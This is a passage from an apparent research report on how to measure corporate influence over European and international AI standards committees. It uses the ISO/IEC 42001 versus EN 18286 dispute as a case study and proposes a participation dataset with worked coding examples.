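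They then took 1,046 patents, held by 43 firms, that later patents on the third-generation mobile standard had cited. For each year, they estimated whether a firm's contacts raised the odds that one of its patents would receive such a citation. After the merger, each contact made through the alliance or its predecessors added about 0.45% more to the odds than it had before. Fifty contacts would add about 25%. The estimate is borderline significant, and it is significant only at the 10% level when the model also controls for contacts through 3GPP's own committees.

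This is one of the more careful designs in the field, but it has weaknesses. A citation shows that one company's invention builds on another's, not that a company changed the wording of a standard. The stated reason for the merger was growing overlap between the consortia's fields. If those fields were also becoming more important to mobile phones, their members' patents would have attracted more citations even without the merger. The estimated effect of contacts through 3GPP's own committees also changes from positive in the basic model to negative in the merger model, which suggests that the data do not cleanly separate the two kinds of contact.

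An equivalent test for AI standards would need a change in participation that no company had sought. The small drafting groups that JTC 21 set up after October 2025 don't qualify, because their members were chosen for already being active. Meeting locations are more promising, because SC 42 arranges its plenaries far ahead and a trade union or small firm is more likely to attend one nearby than one in Sydney. Better still, a funder with more applicants than travel grants could award the grants by lottery. Each standard has only one final text, so the researcher would have to compare clauses or comments to see whether points raised by lottery winners were accepted more often than those raised by losers.

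### Distance from what the firm wanted

Political scientists who study lobbying in Brussels often measure preference attainment, which is how close a decision comes to what a participant wanted. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, reviews this method and its main alternatives. The method's main advantage is that it does not require anyone to have seen the lobbying. If a firm shaped a decision through private dinners, or because officials feared it would move its factory, the decision should still be closer to what the firm wanted.

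Suppose a researcher scores a clause on software testing from 0 (no binding requirement) to 10 (the strictest version anyone has proposed). The draft scores 8, a firm wants 3, and the final text scores 5. The text has moved 3 of the 5 points toward the firm's position, or 60% of the distance.

The 60% shows how pleased the firm should be. How much influence it had depends on where the text would have ended without it.

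| Where the text would have ended without the firm | Distance covered | The firm's influence |
|---|---|---|
| 8, because nobody else wanted a change | 60% | 3 points |
| 5, because technical limits ruled out anything stricter | 60% | None |
| 9, because a consumer group was winning the argument | 60% | 4 points |
| 4, because the firm's lobbying annoyed the other members | 60% | 1 point in the wrong direction |

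The second row is probably common in technical work. If the engineers discover that no laboratory can run the tests in the original draft, they will relax the clause whichever firms take part. The third row shows what Dür calls counteractive lobbying, in which a group prevents a worse outcome. A firm that keeps the clause at 8 while others push for 10 would score zero for distance covered but still have 2 points of influence.

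The score also depends on knowing what the firm really wanted. If it publicly asks for 1 as a bargaining position, it gets only 3 of the 7 points it asked for, or 43%. A more cautious firm that asks for 5, because it expects to get no more, scores 100% for the same result. And if the firm supplied the first draft, already at 3, and nobody changes it, there is no movement to measure.

Researchers also have to choose the starting point. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014), which draws on a large project on EU lobbying, shows that assessments of success differ depending on whether they account for the reversion point, the situation that would continue if no decision were made. In the testing example, suppose an older and laxer standard at 4 stays in force if the committee fails to agree. The new text at 5 is then further from the firm's goal than the old standard, so the firm lost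 even though the text moved 60% of the way from the draft to its goal.

Dür applied preference attainment to 19 aspects of the EU's position in the Doha trade talks, and other researchers have used samples of 15 or 26 decisions. With enough cases, some of the errors should cancel out. But a simple average can mislead, because a firm that wins on 2 clauses out of 10 may have won on the only two that affect its products.

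One of the larger American projects studied 98 issues that randomly chosen Washington lobbyists had worked on. Dür reports that money was a weak predictor of success and that business was only slightly more successful than other groups. This is a reason to doubt counts of badges or seats as a measure of influence, since money is more reliable at getting people into the room than at getting them the result they want. The finding may not hold for standards committees, though, because the project covered the US federal government, where there is often an opponent with money, while the other side may have nobody on a standards committee.

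In a variant of the method called paired comparisons, the researcher compares every possible pair of participants and gives a point to whichever wanted something closer to the final decision. (Dür's printed formula gives the point to the one further away, which appears to be a mistake.) The researcher then discounts successes that had other causes and adds up the points. Ten participants make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, so the method suits small negotiations.

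Its best-known test was on the 1992 climate treaty, which set up the COPs. The United States scored much lower on influence than the EU or Japan, and only slightly higher than the oil-exporting countries. Dür suspects that this result comes from a flaw in the method, which understates the influence of anyone with an extreme position. The United States may have moved the treaty a long way towards its own position and still ended up further from the final text than a government that wanted the compromise all along. The test also compared governments, so it doesn't show whether the companies on their delegations had any influence.

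### Comparing the texts themselves

Some researchers use software to estimate each participant's position from its documents. This lets them cover far more groups than they could interview. According to LSE's *Book Review* (2013), the political scientist Heike Klüver compared the European Commission's initial proposals, the final legislation and interest groups' submissions to the Commission's consultations. Klüver used Wordfish, which places documents on a scale according to how often they use particular words. In *The Power of Information*, Klüver analysed 2,696 interest groups this way and concluded that success depended on the information supplied by a whole coalition with the same goal, not by any single group.

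If the same holds for standards, researchers should calculate success rates for coalitions rather than for single companies. Google and Microsoft sought some changes to the EU's Code of Practice in identical words, and these would count as one coalition's result. A researcher would need to know who else wanted a change before crediting either firm with it.

Counting words is riskier for standards than for legislation. Replacing "shall" with "should" changes only one common word, which would hardly affect Wordfish's estimates. Two documents can also use the same words to argue for opposite positions.

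A finer method tracks individual duties from the proposed rule to the final one. *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) examines rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which must publish a proposal and consider public comments before it finalises a rule. Fan and Yao used a language model to help pick out each duty in the proposals, such as a deadline or a reporting requirement, and to match it with the comments that addressed it. They then checked whether the agency had kept, reworded, changed or dropped the duty in the final rule. Their sample had 70,075 comments, and 29 of the 36 rulemakings they chose yielded 12,243 usable duties.

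The agency revised 69.0% of the duties that at least five commenters had addressed and 51.5% of the others. This gap is weak evidence that comments work, because within the same rulemaking it was smaller and could easily have been chance. Some rules are more contested or less finished, and those attract both comments and revisions. Most of the revisions concerned duties on which nobody had commented. Opposition did not seem to help either, since the agency revised 62.3% of the duties that someone had opposed and 68.3% of those that someone had supported.

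Fan and Yao also had people judge which comments addressed which duties without seeing the language model's labels, and their judgments largely matched the model's. But a common shortcut, scoring how similar the old and new wording are, could not reliably separate an editorial fix from a real change in what a company must do. Measuring how much of an international standard survives in a European one would involve the same difficulty. Fan and Yao also cite a study of 854 federal rules, which found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no change in response.

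The same steps would work for JTC 21, with the draft sent out for public enquiry as the proposal and the published standard as the final rule, but the full set of comments isn't public. Some organisations publish theirs, but a sample of only those would over-represent groups that like publicity. JTC 21 could release the full comment file with each name replaced by the type of organisation, which would be enough for this test.

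### Following one decision step by step

In process tracing, the researcher studies a single decision and looks for evidence at each step between a group's activity and the result: what the group wanted, whom it met, how decision-makers responded, and whether the group was satisfied afterwards. Dür cites Maria Green Cowles's study of the European Round Table of Industrialists, a club of company leaders, and the 1986 treaty that launched the EU's single market. Cowles pointed to the club's access to key politicians, the appearance of its ideas in their decisions, and the timing.

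The political scientists Michele Betsill and Elisabeth Corell adapted the approach to NGOs at environmental negotiations. They matched evidence of what NGOs did, such as advising delegates or circulating text, with evidence of what happened in the talks: how negotiators described the problem, which items reached the agenda, whether key governments changed position, and which wording was kept. They also asked what would probably have happened if the NGOs had stayed away. The same questions can be asked about an oil company's staff on a government delegation, or a software company's staff on a mirror committee.

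The method tends to miss influence because private conversations leave gaps in the evidence, which a strict researcher may treat as proof that nothing happened. Interviews can fill gaps, but people misremember, and they have reasons to exaggerate or play down their own part. Dür notes that in EU trade policy, NGOs and business lobbyists each complain that the other side has the influence.

Researchers can also disagree about what counts as influence. One case study examined an oil industry forum that blocked a European compensation fund for oil spills and got decisions moved to the international level. Its author concluded that the forum was not particularly influential because it had affected only technical questions. Dür reasonably disagrees, since the forum got what it wanted. Anyone studying AI standards should decide beforehand whether technical changes count as influence, because nearly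 everything a company changes there will look technical.

Dür thinks process tracing probably underestimates influence and preference attainment probably overestimates it, and recommends using both. That is sensible, but it takes a lot of work, and it is not obvious what to do when the two methods disagree.

### The case of ISO/IEC 42001

The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 is the best AI case for testing these methods, because people on several sides have described it and both resulting texts are public. Article 17 of the AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. When JTC 21 needed a standard for this, SC 42 had one that looked suitable. An agreement between CEN and ISO gives international work "appropriate priority" where it meets European legal needs. So ordinary practice favoured adopting ISO/IEC 42001 even without lobbying.

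Large American technology companies reportedly pushed for it, with a Microsoft employee as editor on both committees. They also had a commercial reason, since one standard for every market is cheaper than two. They may have preferred its lighter demands as well, but the account by Corporate Europe Observatory includes no explanation from the companies.

Hallensleben, JTC 21's chair, objected that ISO/IEC 42001 deals with an organisation and its processes, while the AI Act deals with products. An expert on both committees feared that ISO's definition of risk would let companies weigh people's rights against profit.

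The Commission's research centre also concluded in 2023 that important parts of the international work did not fit the Act. In January 2025 the Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that ISO/IEC 42001 in particular did not align with the Act, and it later repeated this to the Ombudsman.

By then JTC 21 had reached the line-by-line compromise that led to EN 18286, after a delay of more than a year.

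| Method | What it would probably have recorded | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Counting members | Large technology companies well represented | The whole dispute |
| Counting editors | A success for Microsoft on both committees | The group's refusal to adopt the text |
| Statistical association | One defeat for well-connected firms | The reason for it |
| Preference attainment, adopted or not | A failure for the companies | Wording that survived, and the delay |
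| Preference attainment, clause by clause | A partial success | Wording that any such standard would contain |
| Process tracing | The push, the objections and the compromise | The companies' motives, and anything settled in private |

The table's verdicts on the same companies range from success to failure. Counting members and editors is the least accurate method, since both counts would have predicted that JTC 21 would adopt the international text. Process tracing gives the fullest answer, but it relies mainly on one unnamed expert for its account of the companies' push.

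It is also hard to say whether the experts who opposed ISO/IEC 42001 influenced the result. If they had given in, the Commission would probably have refused to cite the standard, and JTC 21 would have had to start again. In that case the experts saved time but did not change which text Europe ended up with. But the Commission may have formed its view partly by listening to them, since its officials sit in on the meetings. Dated records of who first raised the problem would help to settle this, but the public accounts date only the Commission's letter, not the objections inside the committee.

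A passage-by-passage comparison of ISO/IEC 42001 with EN 18286 could overstate what the companies gained from the wording. Some shared passages would have appeared anyway, because any quality management standard has rules on keeping documents and checking one's own work. Excluding passages that also match ISO 9001, ISO's older general quality standard, would give a fairer estimate of how much of EN 18286 came from ISO/IEC 42001, but it would not show which companies were responsible for those passages.

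The later dates give only limited support to the interviewees' suspicion that large companies wanted the delay, which kept the work at the international level for longer. Despite the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 was the first of the AI Act's harmonised standards to be finished, so the dispute cannot by itself explain why the European standards were late enough to help postpone the law. It could have contributed, because it may have taken up experts whom the other drafts needed, and the disagreement over the definition of risk reached beyond this one standard. Without the lost year, and with everything else unchanged, EN 18286 might have been ready by about mid-2025, more than a year before the high-risk rules were originally due to apply.

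## What insiders report that the records do not show

The fullest account of the ISO/IEC 42001 dispute relies on one unnamed expert, because JTC 21's minutes are closed. Outsiders depend on similar testimony for most of what they know about how companies behave inside AI standards committees. Interviewees can describe conduct that does not appear on a roster, but their accounts also depend on what they wanted from the process.

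### Who the interviewers spoke to

For *Bias baked in*, Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standard-setting. Those it quotes by name include JTC 21 chair Sebastian Hallensleben, Natalia Giorgi of ETUC, Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, and Camille Dornier, who had followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC. None of them spoke for a technology company. The most serious claims come from people who asked to stay anonymous, which is understandable because the code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another. The group explained how it carried out its LinkedIn search but not how it chose interviewees.

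The largest set of interviews is in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, for which the Oxford researchers Roberts and Ziosi spoke to 50 experts about whether standards could make large language models fairer. They sought contrasting views from people who write standards at the established bodies, people in rival industry groups, and people in governments and companies who would use the standards. Corporate influence was only one of their topics, and most of what they heard concerns the international bodies rather than JTC 21.

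For *A peek into European standards making for AI* (2024), Gornet and Herman sat in on JTC 21 group meetings and interviewed 16 experts. They found that people from public and private, large and small organisations had different experiences of the work, but all agreed that the procedures were hard to understand. For *European AI Standards* (2025), Kilian, Jäck and Ebel interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI and will have to apply the standards, including the model developer Mistral.

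Karen Yeung, a law professor, and Patricia Shaw, a consultant, wrote a widely noticed critique of the European standard-setting process. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* presents it as expert argument rather than an interview study. The critique is useful for its reasoning and proposed remedy, but it adds little independent evidence of what companies did.

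### One employer, several countries

An expert with long experience of AI standards told Corporate Europe Observatory about seeing people from seven countries raise their hands and make very similar points. It looked like consensus, the expert said, until one realised that "they all have the same line manager". Dornier described an expert from one country defending a comment by an expert from another when both worked for the same company.

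Under the consensus rule, seven supporters in a working group have no more formal standing than one. But support from seven countries looks broad, and it may persuade a doubtful member to give up or a convenor to move on. If JTC 21's minutes identify people only by name and national body, as the online platform does, even members could not tell from them that supporters from different countries share an employer. 3GPP's attendance lists would show this, because they give each person's employer.

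The seven-country story doesn't fit easily with the group's own list, which shows no company with more than four current employees on JTC 21. The LinkedIn search may have missed some employees, the seven may have included consultants, or the story may be about another committee. Dornier's recollection involves only two colleagues, so it is easier to accept as a description of JTC 21.

Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees reported a related practice at ISO and IEC, where companies place experts on several national committees to influence the positions those countries take. Since each country has one vote, this could matter more than the show of hands. The published French and British rosters confirm that the same companies sit on several committees. The only evidence that their staff coordinate is testimony, and the interviewees' accounts include no example of a decision that went differently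 because of it.

### Consultants who speak for someone else

Sources also suggested to Corporate Europe Observatory that large companies pay consultants to join a national committee in a country where the companies have no office, or to "stuff it with allies", as one expert put it. At a JTC 21 meeting, other participants hear only the consultant's name and country. Consultants don't have to declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent.

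Even a complete roster listing every participant's employer would not reveal this route. The entry would show a small consultancy, and a researcher might classify the person as "independent", as the experts may have classified themselves in JTC 21's questionnaire. Detecting this route would require a declaration of clients, which Corporate Europe Observatory requested in its complaint to the Ombudsman.

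The evidence for this practice is thin. The sources "suggested" it without naming a company or describing a contract, which outsiders would rarely see. A consultant may also have several clients with conflicting interests, or attend mainly to learn what to sell them.

The Commission also used a consultancy, Ernst & Young, to assess draft European standards under other laws, and the firm has people on JTC 21. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that the firm would not assess the AI standards, and the Commission's own staff now assess them.

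### The few who do the writing

A national committee officer said that at most five people write the standards, but did not say whom they work for. Corporate Europe Observatory infers that few besides the largest technology companies can afford to be that active. An interviewee told Roberts and Ziosi that large technology companies pay experts to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five hours.

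Eighty hours is probably a figure of speech, but the contrast holds with a normal working week. If a committee has ten company experts who each give 40 hours a week and ten civil society experts who each give five, the roster is evenly split, but the companies supply 400 of the 450 hours, or 89%. An attendance list would also miss most of this difference, because someone who wrote half the draft and someone who first opened it that morning both count as present.

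Those with time can also supply the starting text. According to Shrishak, when a draft begins from an empty page, a company can submit its internal policy. This can shape the standard's framing and reduce the company's compliance costs, since the closer the standard is to the policy, the easier it is for the company to comply. Counts of amendments miss this influence because the company has no need to amend its own words. The practice can also be innocent, since a policy that a company already follows is at least workable, and a committee short of time may be glad of it.

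The American standards agency NIST is trying to open up this stage with "zero drafts", preliminary texts that it develops with a wider range of people and then offers to the formal committees. Britain's AI Standards Hub has run a pilot that collects outside comments on drafts. Some civil society participants told Roberts and Ziosi that anything less than full participation would not give them meaningful influence.

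### Positions settled beforehand

Shrishak told Corporate Europe Observatory that if he were a large company, he would send his best people to the German and French committees and then have the same message repeated everywhere. He said problems get solved "before it comes to the table". His example was hypothetical, but the group says other insiders confirmed that large companies do work through several national committees.

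JTC 21's comment files and ballots name only countries, so the company behind such a position might appear only in the national committee's own minutes. The testimony does not show how often a company gets its way at this stage. A company's employee on the British committee is one of 89 members, and the committee has to reach consensus. A company advantage is more plausible where, as the officer described, only about twenty people follow the subject.

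Minutes are also a poor guide to what happens in the plenary. A JTC 21 expert explained that a delegate can support a proposal half-heartedly, ask for clarification at a useful moment, or abstain in a way that prompts everyone else to object. The minutes would record a vote in favour, a question and an abstention. A head of delegation could do all of this without departing from the national position.

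Informal talks between meetings are the hardest route of influence to document. Many corporate experts sit on both JTC 21 and SC 42, and several interviewees said colleagues would mention at JTC 21 that they were about to discuss a file in the international committee. People without a seat in SC 42 missed that discussion. Gornet and Herman's interviewees also described standardisation as a highly diplomatic arena. None of these accounts includes an example of a clause agreed in private, so they are evidence of unequal access to discussion but only weak evidence about its results.

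### Moving the work to another body

Companies can also press for the work to take place where their critics are absent. Hallensleben said that global companies want European standards to be as close as possible to international ones. Dornier said that the four EU-funded organisations have no automatic place at ISO and IEC, and that they would have to double their resources to take part there. ETUC does have a formal link with SC 42, so its main obstacles are money and staff. JTC 21's records could therefore look balanced while the decisive drafting happened in a committee that few trade unionists or consumer experts attend.

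Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI were largely absent from the standards bodies. Internet companies had to agree on standards for their products to connect, but an AI model works without any agreed standard on safety or fairness. Interviewees said the developers preferred faster institutions that publish similar guidance. For example, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, writes technical reports, and the engineering consortium MLCommons produces safety tests. A measure based on SC 42 rosters would therefore give OpenAI a score close to zero, even if other companies were following rules it had helped to write elsewhere.

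Public authorities also choose venues. The Commission did not ask ETSI, the European telecoms standards body, to write standards for the AI Act, reportedly because it thought American and Chinese companies had become dominant there. A low count of those companies in JTC 21 would partly reflect that choice.

### Where the records overstate companies

The same testimony suggests that rosters can exaggerate corporate activity. If only about twenty members of a national committee follow the work, most of the companies on a long list are probably silent. Some presumably join to get early warning of rules they will have to meet. Corporate Europe Observatory found that most of the European companies on JTC 21 had only one person there, and its sources called every sectoral lobby except the large technology companies negligible. A count that gives a medical device maker the same weight as Microsoft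 would therefore overstate the device maker's influence and understate Microsoft's.

An employer's interests may also have little to do with what an engineer says. Several JTC 21 experts had worked or were still working on AI for NATO, national militaries or security contractors, so a researcher coding by affiliation might report a defence lobby on the committee. Hallensleben said he could not recall any instance of an apparent military or defence industry agenda. He has an interest in defending his committee, but Corporate Europe Observatory, which went looking for the connection, also concluded that it did not amount to an active lobby. Company engineers may be just as independent, as the ISO rules expect them to be, on questions that don't affect their employer's products. The published interviews contain little direct evidence on this because critics of companies dominate them.

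The civil society and independent experts whom Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed said they were making a positive difference to the protection of fundamental rights in the working groups. They were judging their own work, and Dornier was more cautious, saying that the test would come after the votes. But the organisation also observed that these experts are very active, and in a group where five people write, an active critic could matter more than a 9% share of the members suggests.

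StandICT.eu, an EU-backed programme that pays experts to take part in standards work, has published a newcomer's account of proposing a definition in one of their first meetings. The group discussed the definition on its merits and adopted it in a resolution. A funding programme has an incentive to publish encouraging stories, and the definition may not have conflicted with anyone's interests. Still, the account describes a specific success by someone without years of experience, and most of the complaints are less specific.

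### What it costs to take part

Civil society experts describe barriers that start with access. One participant from a non-profit organisation told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months to get the committee's documents. An interviewee of Roberts and Ziosi estimated that a newcomer would need more than 18 months to become comfortable in the process. The Commission first requested standards for the AI Act in May 2023, with an original deadline of April 2025. By that estimate, someone who joined on the day of the request would have needed until at least November 2024, about five months before the deadline.

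Participants usually pay for their own travel and hotels. They may also have to pay fees to a national body, and standards cost money to read. *Bias baked in* and *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) both report that multinationals have experienced teams, while charities, academics and small firms struggle to keep up. ETUC's Giorgi said that attending the meetings while collecting her members' feedback was a full-time job.

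In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice removed part of the cost when it ruled that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. ISO and IEC responded with a legal challenge, because they and their European counterparts depend on selling standards. The ruling makes finished standards easier to read, but people still need a seat on the committee to change a draft.

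Funding helps only if it is sustained. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees asked for small, continuing grants for academics and for people from poorer countries. Delegates from those countries often abstained because they had taken little part in the discussion. The Ada Lovelace Institute's discussion paper *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) proposed a funded central hub to support civil society groups, building on what ETUC and ANEC already do.

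Some interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that wider participation had slowed the work, because people who could not attend regularly were replaced by new members, who reopened questions on which the group had nearly agreed. This is at least as good an argument for paying the same people to stay as it is against wider participation, though companies could use it that way.

### How far the accounts can be trusted

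Interviews are better at showing that a practice exists than how common it is. Neither Corporate Europe Observatory nor Roberts and Ziosi set out to measure frequency, and phrases such as "multiple interviewees" do not show how many disagreed. Even 50 interviews with people chosen for the variety of their views cannot show what percentage of standards experts would say the same.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, had already criticised lobbying over the AI Act, so people unhappy with the process were probably more willing to speak to it. Several of its sources compete with companies for influence in the committee and may blame corporate tactics for arguments they lost on the merits. Company employees might have given innocent explanations for some of what the sources described, such as colleagues agreeing because they had read the same tests.

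The Oxford researchers had less at stake and recruited more widely, yet they also heard about companies placing staff on several national committees and about a large gap in time and money. That agreement makes those two claims fairly strong, though not as strong as two fully independent confirmations would, because AI standardisation is a small field and the same experts may have spoken to both groups of researchers. The claim about hidden clients lacks similar support.

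The Ombudsman's office saw some of the closed papers during her inquiry, when it inspected documents from the Commission and material that the Commission had obtained from the standards bodies. Her published decision concerns the Commission's oversight, so it neither confirms nor refutes what the interviewees said about companies.

### The case for industry at the table

In January 2025 the European Commission called industry's majority "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. The following year it told the Ombudsman that industry no longer had a majority, but still called industry's role central. Turning a legal duty into a specification takes people who know how the systems work. Companies are also the main users of harmonised standards, which they follow to be sure that they are meeting the law. A standard they cannot apply does not give them that assurance or protect anyone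 else.

The argument is stronger because the Commission, when deciding whether to accept a standard, looks for reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. Someone who has run such tests on a working product is well placed to say which requirements a laboratory could check. In StandICT.eu's *Lauriane Aufrant*, a JTC 21 expert says there are too few experts for what the Commission had requested, and Gornet and Herman's interviewees also reported a general shortage. If company engineers left, there might be nobody to replace them.

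Corporate Europe Observatory suggested rules modelled on those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that such rules would exclude every company that provides an AI system, including small European firms as well as Google.

CEN and CENELEC say they have done more than usual to inform the public, with a website for JTC 21, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter that had about 500 subscribers. They also say that anyone can comment during the public enquiry. The newsletter is largely the work of ETUC, a trade union body that deserves some of the credit for this openness.

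Giorgi agreed that leaving technical details to standards has advantages, since a law that contained them all would be even more complex, but she objected to private organisations deciding questions of fundamental rights. Engineers can measure how much more often a hiring system rejects women than men, but how large a difference is acceptable is a legal and political question. The American "four-fifths rule" treats a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate as a possible sign of discrimination, so a system that accepts 50 of every 100 men should accept at least 40 of every 100 women. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that a system following the rule would be illegal to deploy in Britain.

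Roberts and Ziosi say that participants in standards bodies have to present disagreements on technical grounds, which favours those with the most technical staff even when the dispute is about values. Davis and Schmidt see a resulting dilemma, because the bodies arguably lack the legitimacy to settle disputes over values themselves, and people with opposed interests may be unable to reach consensus.

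The need for expertise also does little to justify secrecy. The Commission's point about conflicts of interest is a good argument against banning interested parties, but Corporate Europe Observatory also asked for the publication of experts' affiliations and consultants' clients, which would not exclude any engineers. The Commission has cited personal data and copyright, and said that the effect of disclosure on CEN and CENELEC's business model would need assessment. Those concerns are reasonable for draft texts, which the two bodies hope to sell in finished form, but much weaker for a list of organisations without people's names.

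The Commission's other safeguard is its own review of the finished text, which the European Ombudsman judged meaningful in November 2026. But the Commission says it may not interfere with technical content that meets the legal requirements. Several versions of a clause could meet them, some stricter than others, and the committee would still choose among them.

Under Yeung and Shaw's "twin track" proposal, CEN and CENELEC would continue to write standards that make products work together or provide minimum health and safety protection. Where a product affects many groups whose interests conflict with the provider's, the Commission would instead preside over drafting "common specifications", which the AI Act allows as a substitute for harmonised standards. Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) argues in *Common Specifications* (2025) that these specifications should remain an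 exception, because harmonised standards promote innovation and legal certainty. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to write any, though it would reconsider if the finished standards failed its assessment.

The proposal would put a public authority in charge, but it would not necessarily reduce companies' access. The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting of the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, and the companies that make those models got private workshops with the chairs.

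## Building a participation dataset for AI standards and summits

Many disputes over who sits on AI committees arise because nobody recorded certain facts at the time, such as who was paying a consultant or whether a delegate ever proposed anything. Researchers can recover only some of these facts afterwards, but a committee's secretariat or a summit's host could record most of them on the day with little effort.

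### One row for each person, meeting and role

Each row should record one person at one meeting in one role. An engineer who attends a meeting as an expert and also edits the draft gets two rows. She keeps the same identity number when she changes jobs. A researcher can then count people, attendances or editors from the same table, while a membership list allows only a count of people.

| Field | What to enter | JTC 21 | AI summits |
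|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | The employer on the day, and its parent company | Missing from the platform | The host could ask at registration |
| Paying client | Anyone else who pays for the person's time or travel | Nobody records it | The host could ask at registration |
| Appointing country or body | The national standards body, government or organisation that sent the person | On the platform, behind a login | The host knows it from the invitations |
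| Tier of access | Whether the person could listen, speak, see drafts or edit them | The secretariat could work it out | The host could work it out from session lists |
| Texts proposed | A link to a separate table of texts | In closed comment files | In drafts that governments hold |

The table of texts needs a row for every proposal, recording the clause it concerns, who proposed it, whether it would change what a company must do, and its outcome (accepted, partly accepted, rejected or withdrawn). All versions of a proposal should share one number, so that a proposal accepted on the third attempt counts as one success. Objections need rows too, because otherwise a firm that only blocks proposals would be missing from the data.

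The paying client is the hardest field to fill and probably the most useful one for AI. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported campaign groups' complaint about the consultancies that helped the Commission with the Code of Practice. An employer field would have identified the consultancies but not their other clients.

A consultant on a general retainer can truthfully answer "nobody" when asked "Who pays for your work on this committee?" Asking for a full client list would reveal the retainer, but would also require consultants to disclose much irrelevant and confidential information. A reasonable compromise is to ask them to name any client that sells products the draft would cover and supplies more than, say, a tenth of their income.

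### Ten people and four measures

Suppose an invented working group of ten people holds ten meetings to write a standard for software that sorts job applicants.

| Person | Employer | Meetings | Proposals | Accepted | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Software company | 10 | 12 | 4 | Leads a task group |
| B | Software company | 6 | 3 | 1 | None |
| C | Software company | 2 | 0 | 0 | None |
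| D | Software company | 1 | 0 | 0 | None |
| E | Consultancy | 9 | 3 | 1 | None |
| F | Consultancy | 8 | 5 | 2 | None |
| G | Consultancy | 7 | 2 | 1 | None |
| H | University | 10 | 14 | 9 | None |
| I | University | 3 | 0 | 0 | None |
| J | Market surveillance authority | 10 | 2 | 2 | Chairs the group and a second task group |

Count someone as active if they made at least one proposal. Each kind of employer then comes first on one measure.

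| Measure | Software companies | Consultancies | Universities | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | **4 of 10** | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Active heads | 2 of 7 | **3 of 7** | 1 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Accepted changes | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 | **9 of 20** | 2 of 20 |
| Chairs | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | **2 of 3** |

Small changes to the counting rules alter these results. If "active" meant making at least three proposals, G and J would drop out and the companies would tie with the consultancies at two each. If seven of H's nine accepted changes only corrected wording and everyone else's changed a requirement, counting only the changes to requirements would put the companies ahead on text, with 5 of 13.

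If E and F are working for the company that employs A, the companies have six of the ten heads, four of the seven active heads and eight of the 20 accepted changes, one fewer than the universities. Without a client field, any of the three consultants could be working for a software company, so a researcher could say only that the companies' share of heads is between 40% and 70%.

### Deciding the rules before seeing the data

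Anyone who had the table of ten people first could choose the measure that suited their argument. The rules for sorting people should therefore exist before the researcher opens the data, and they should settle the cases that caused trouble in earlier counts:

- Consultants form their own category in the main result. A second version reassigns them to their clients where the clients are known.
- Former employees count under their current employer, with past jobs and dates in another field.
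- People with two employers count half for each.
- The interest someone represents has its own field. An expert sent by Small Business Standards who runs a software firm is a software employer and a small-business representative.
- "Unknown" remains a category. Dropping the unknowns assumes that they resemble everyone else, which is doubtful when some people have a reason not to say.

Matching names to employers also requires a rule for company mergers. The safest rule is to code each employer under the company that owned it on the date of the meeting. The dataset should keep the original entry beside the coded one so that others can check the decision.

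A second person should then code the same records without seeing the first person's answers. The share of records on which the two agree overstates how reliable the coding is, because two people guessing at random would often agree. Cohen's kappa, a common score, corrects for this. Suppose two coders sort 100 people into industry and other. They both choose industry for 50 people and other for 35, and they disagree about 15. The first coder puts 60 people in industry and the second puts 55, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.60 × 0.55 + 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.51. Their actual agreement is 0.85, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.69.

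A score of 0.69 is usable, but it could hide a serious problem if all 15 disagreements concerned consultants, so researchers should report the score for difficult categories separately. A high score also shows only that the coders were consistent, and two people who read the same out-of-date company web page can agree on the wrong answer.

The main result should be a range wherever there are unknowns, as with the limits for companies and consultancies on JTC 21. The researcher can include a best guess within the range if they explain it.

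Predictions also need to be dated. Before opening the public enquiry comments on JTC 21's risk management draft, a researcher might write that the committee will accept a larger share of substantive comments from companies with someone in the small drafting group than from companies without. She would also state the smallest gap she would treat as meaningful and what she would conclude from a gap in the other direction. She can file the document in a public registry until the data arrive.

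Confirming the prediction would not prove influence, since companies in the drafting group may write better comments. Stating the prediction before looking at the data would stop the researcher from trying many comparisons and reporting the one that worked. In 20 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one looks significant by luck is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

### What the confidentiality rules forbid

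JTC 21 could not supply such a dataset today, partly because of its rules and partly because nobody has collected the data. The CEN and CENELEC code of conduct stops participants from revealing each other's identity or affiliation, but only "when using information received but not included in official minutes", as the European Commission quoted it to the Ombudsman. The clause resembles the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard at a meeting but not who said it.

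This removes the link the dataset needs most, between a person and a text. As worded, though, the clause does not stop an expert from naming her own employer, and it allows disclosure with consent. The secretariat could ask for that consent when experts register.

The copyright policy is a little looser than the rule that keeps working documents inside the cooperating bodies. Experts assign the rights to exploit their contributions to CEN and CENELEC, but the original owner may keep using the material in ways that don't harm the common work. A trade union or a company could probably publish its own proposals. An archive of these proposals would be patchy, because organisations with something to hide would not contribute.

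None of these rules explains why the online platform shows only the national body that appointed each expert. The platform's member list is already behind a login, so it could include each expert's employer there.

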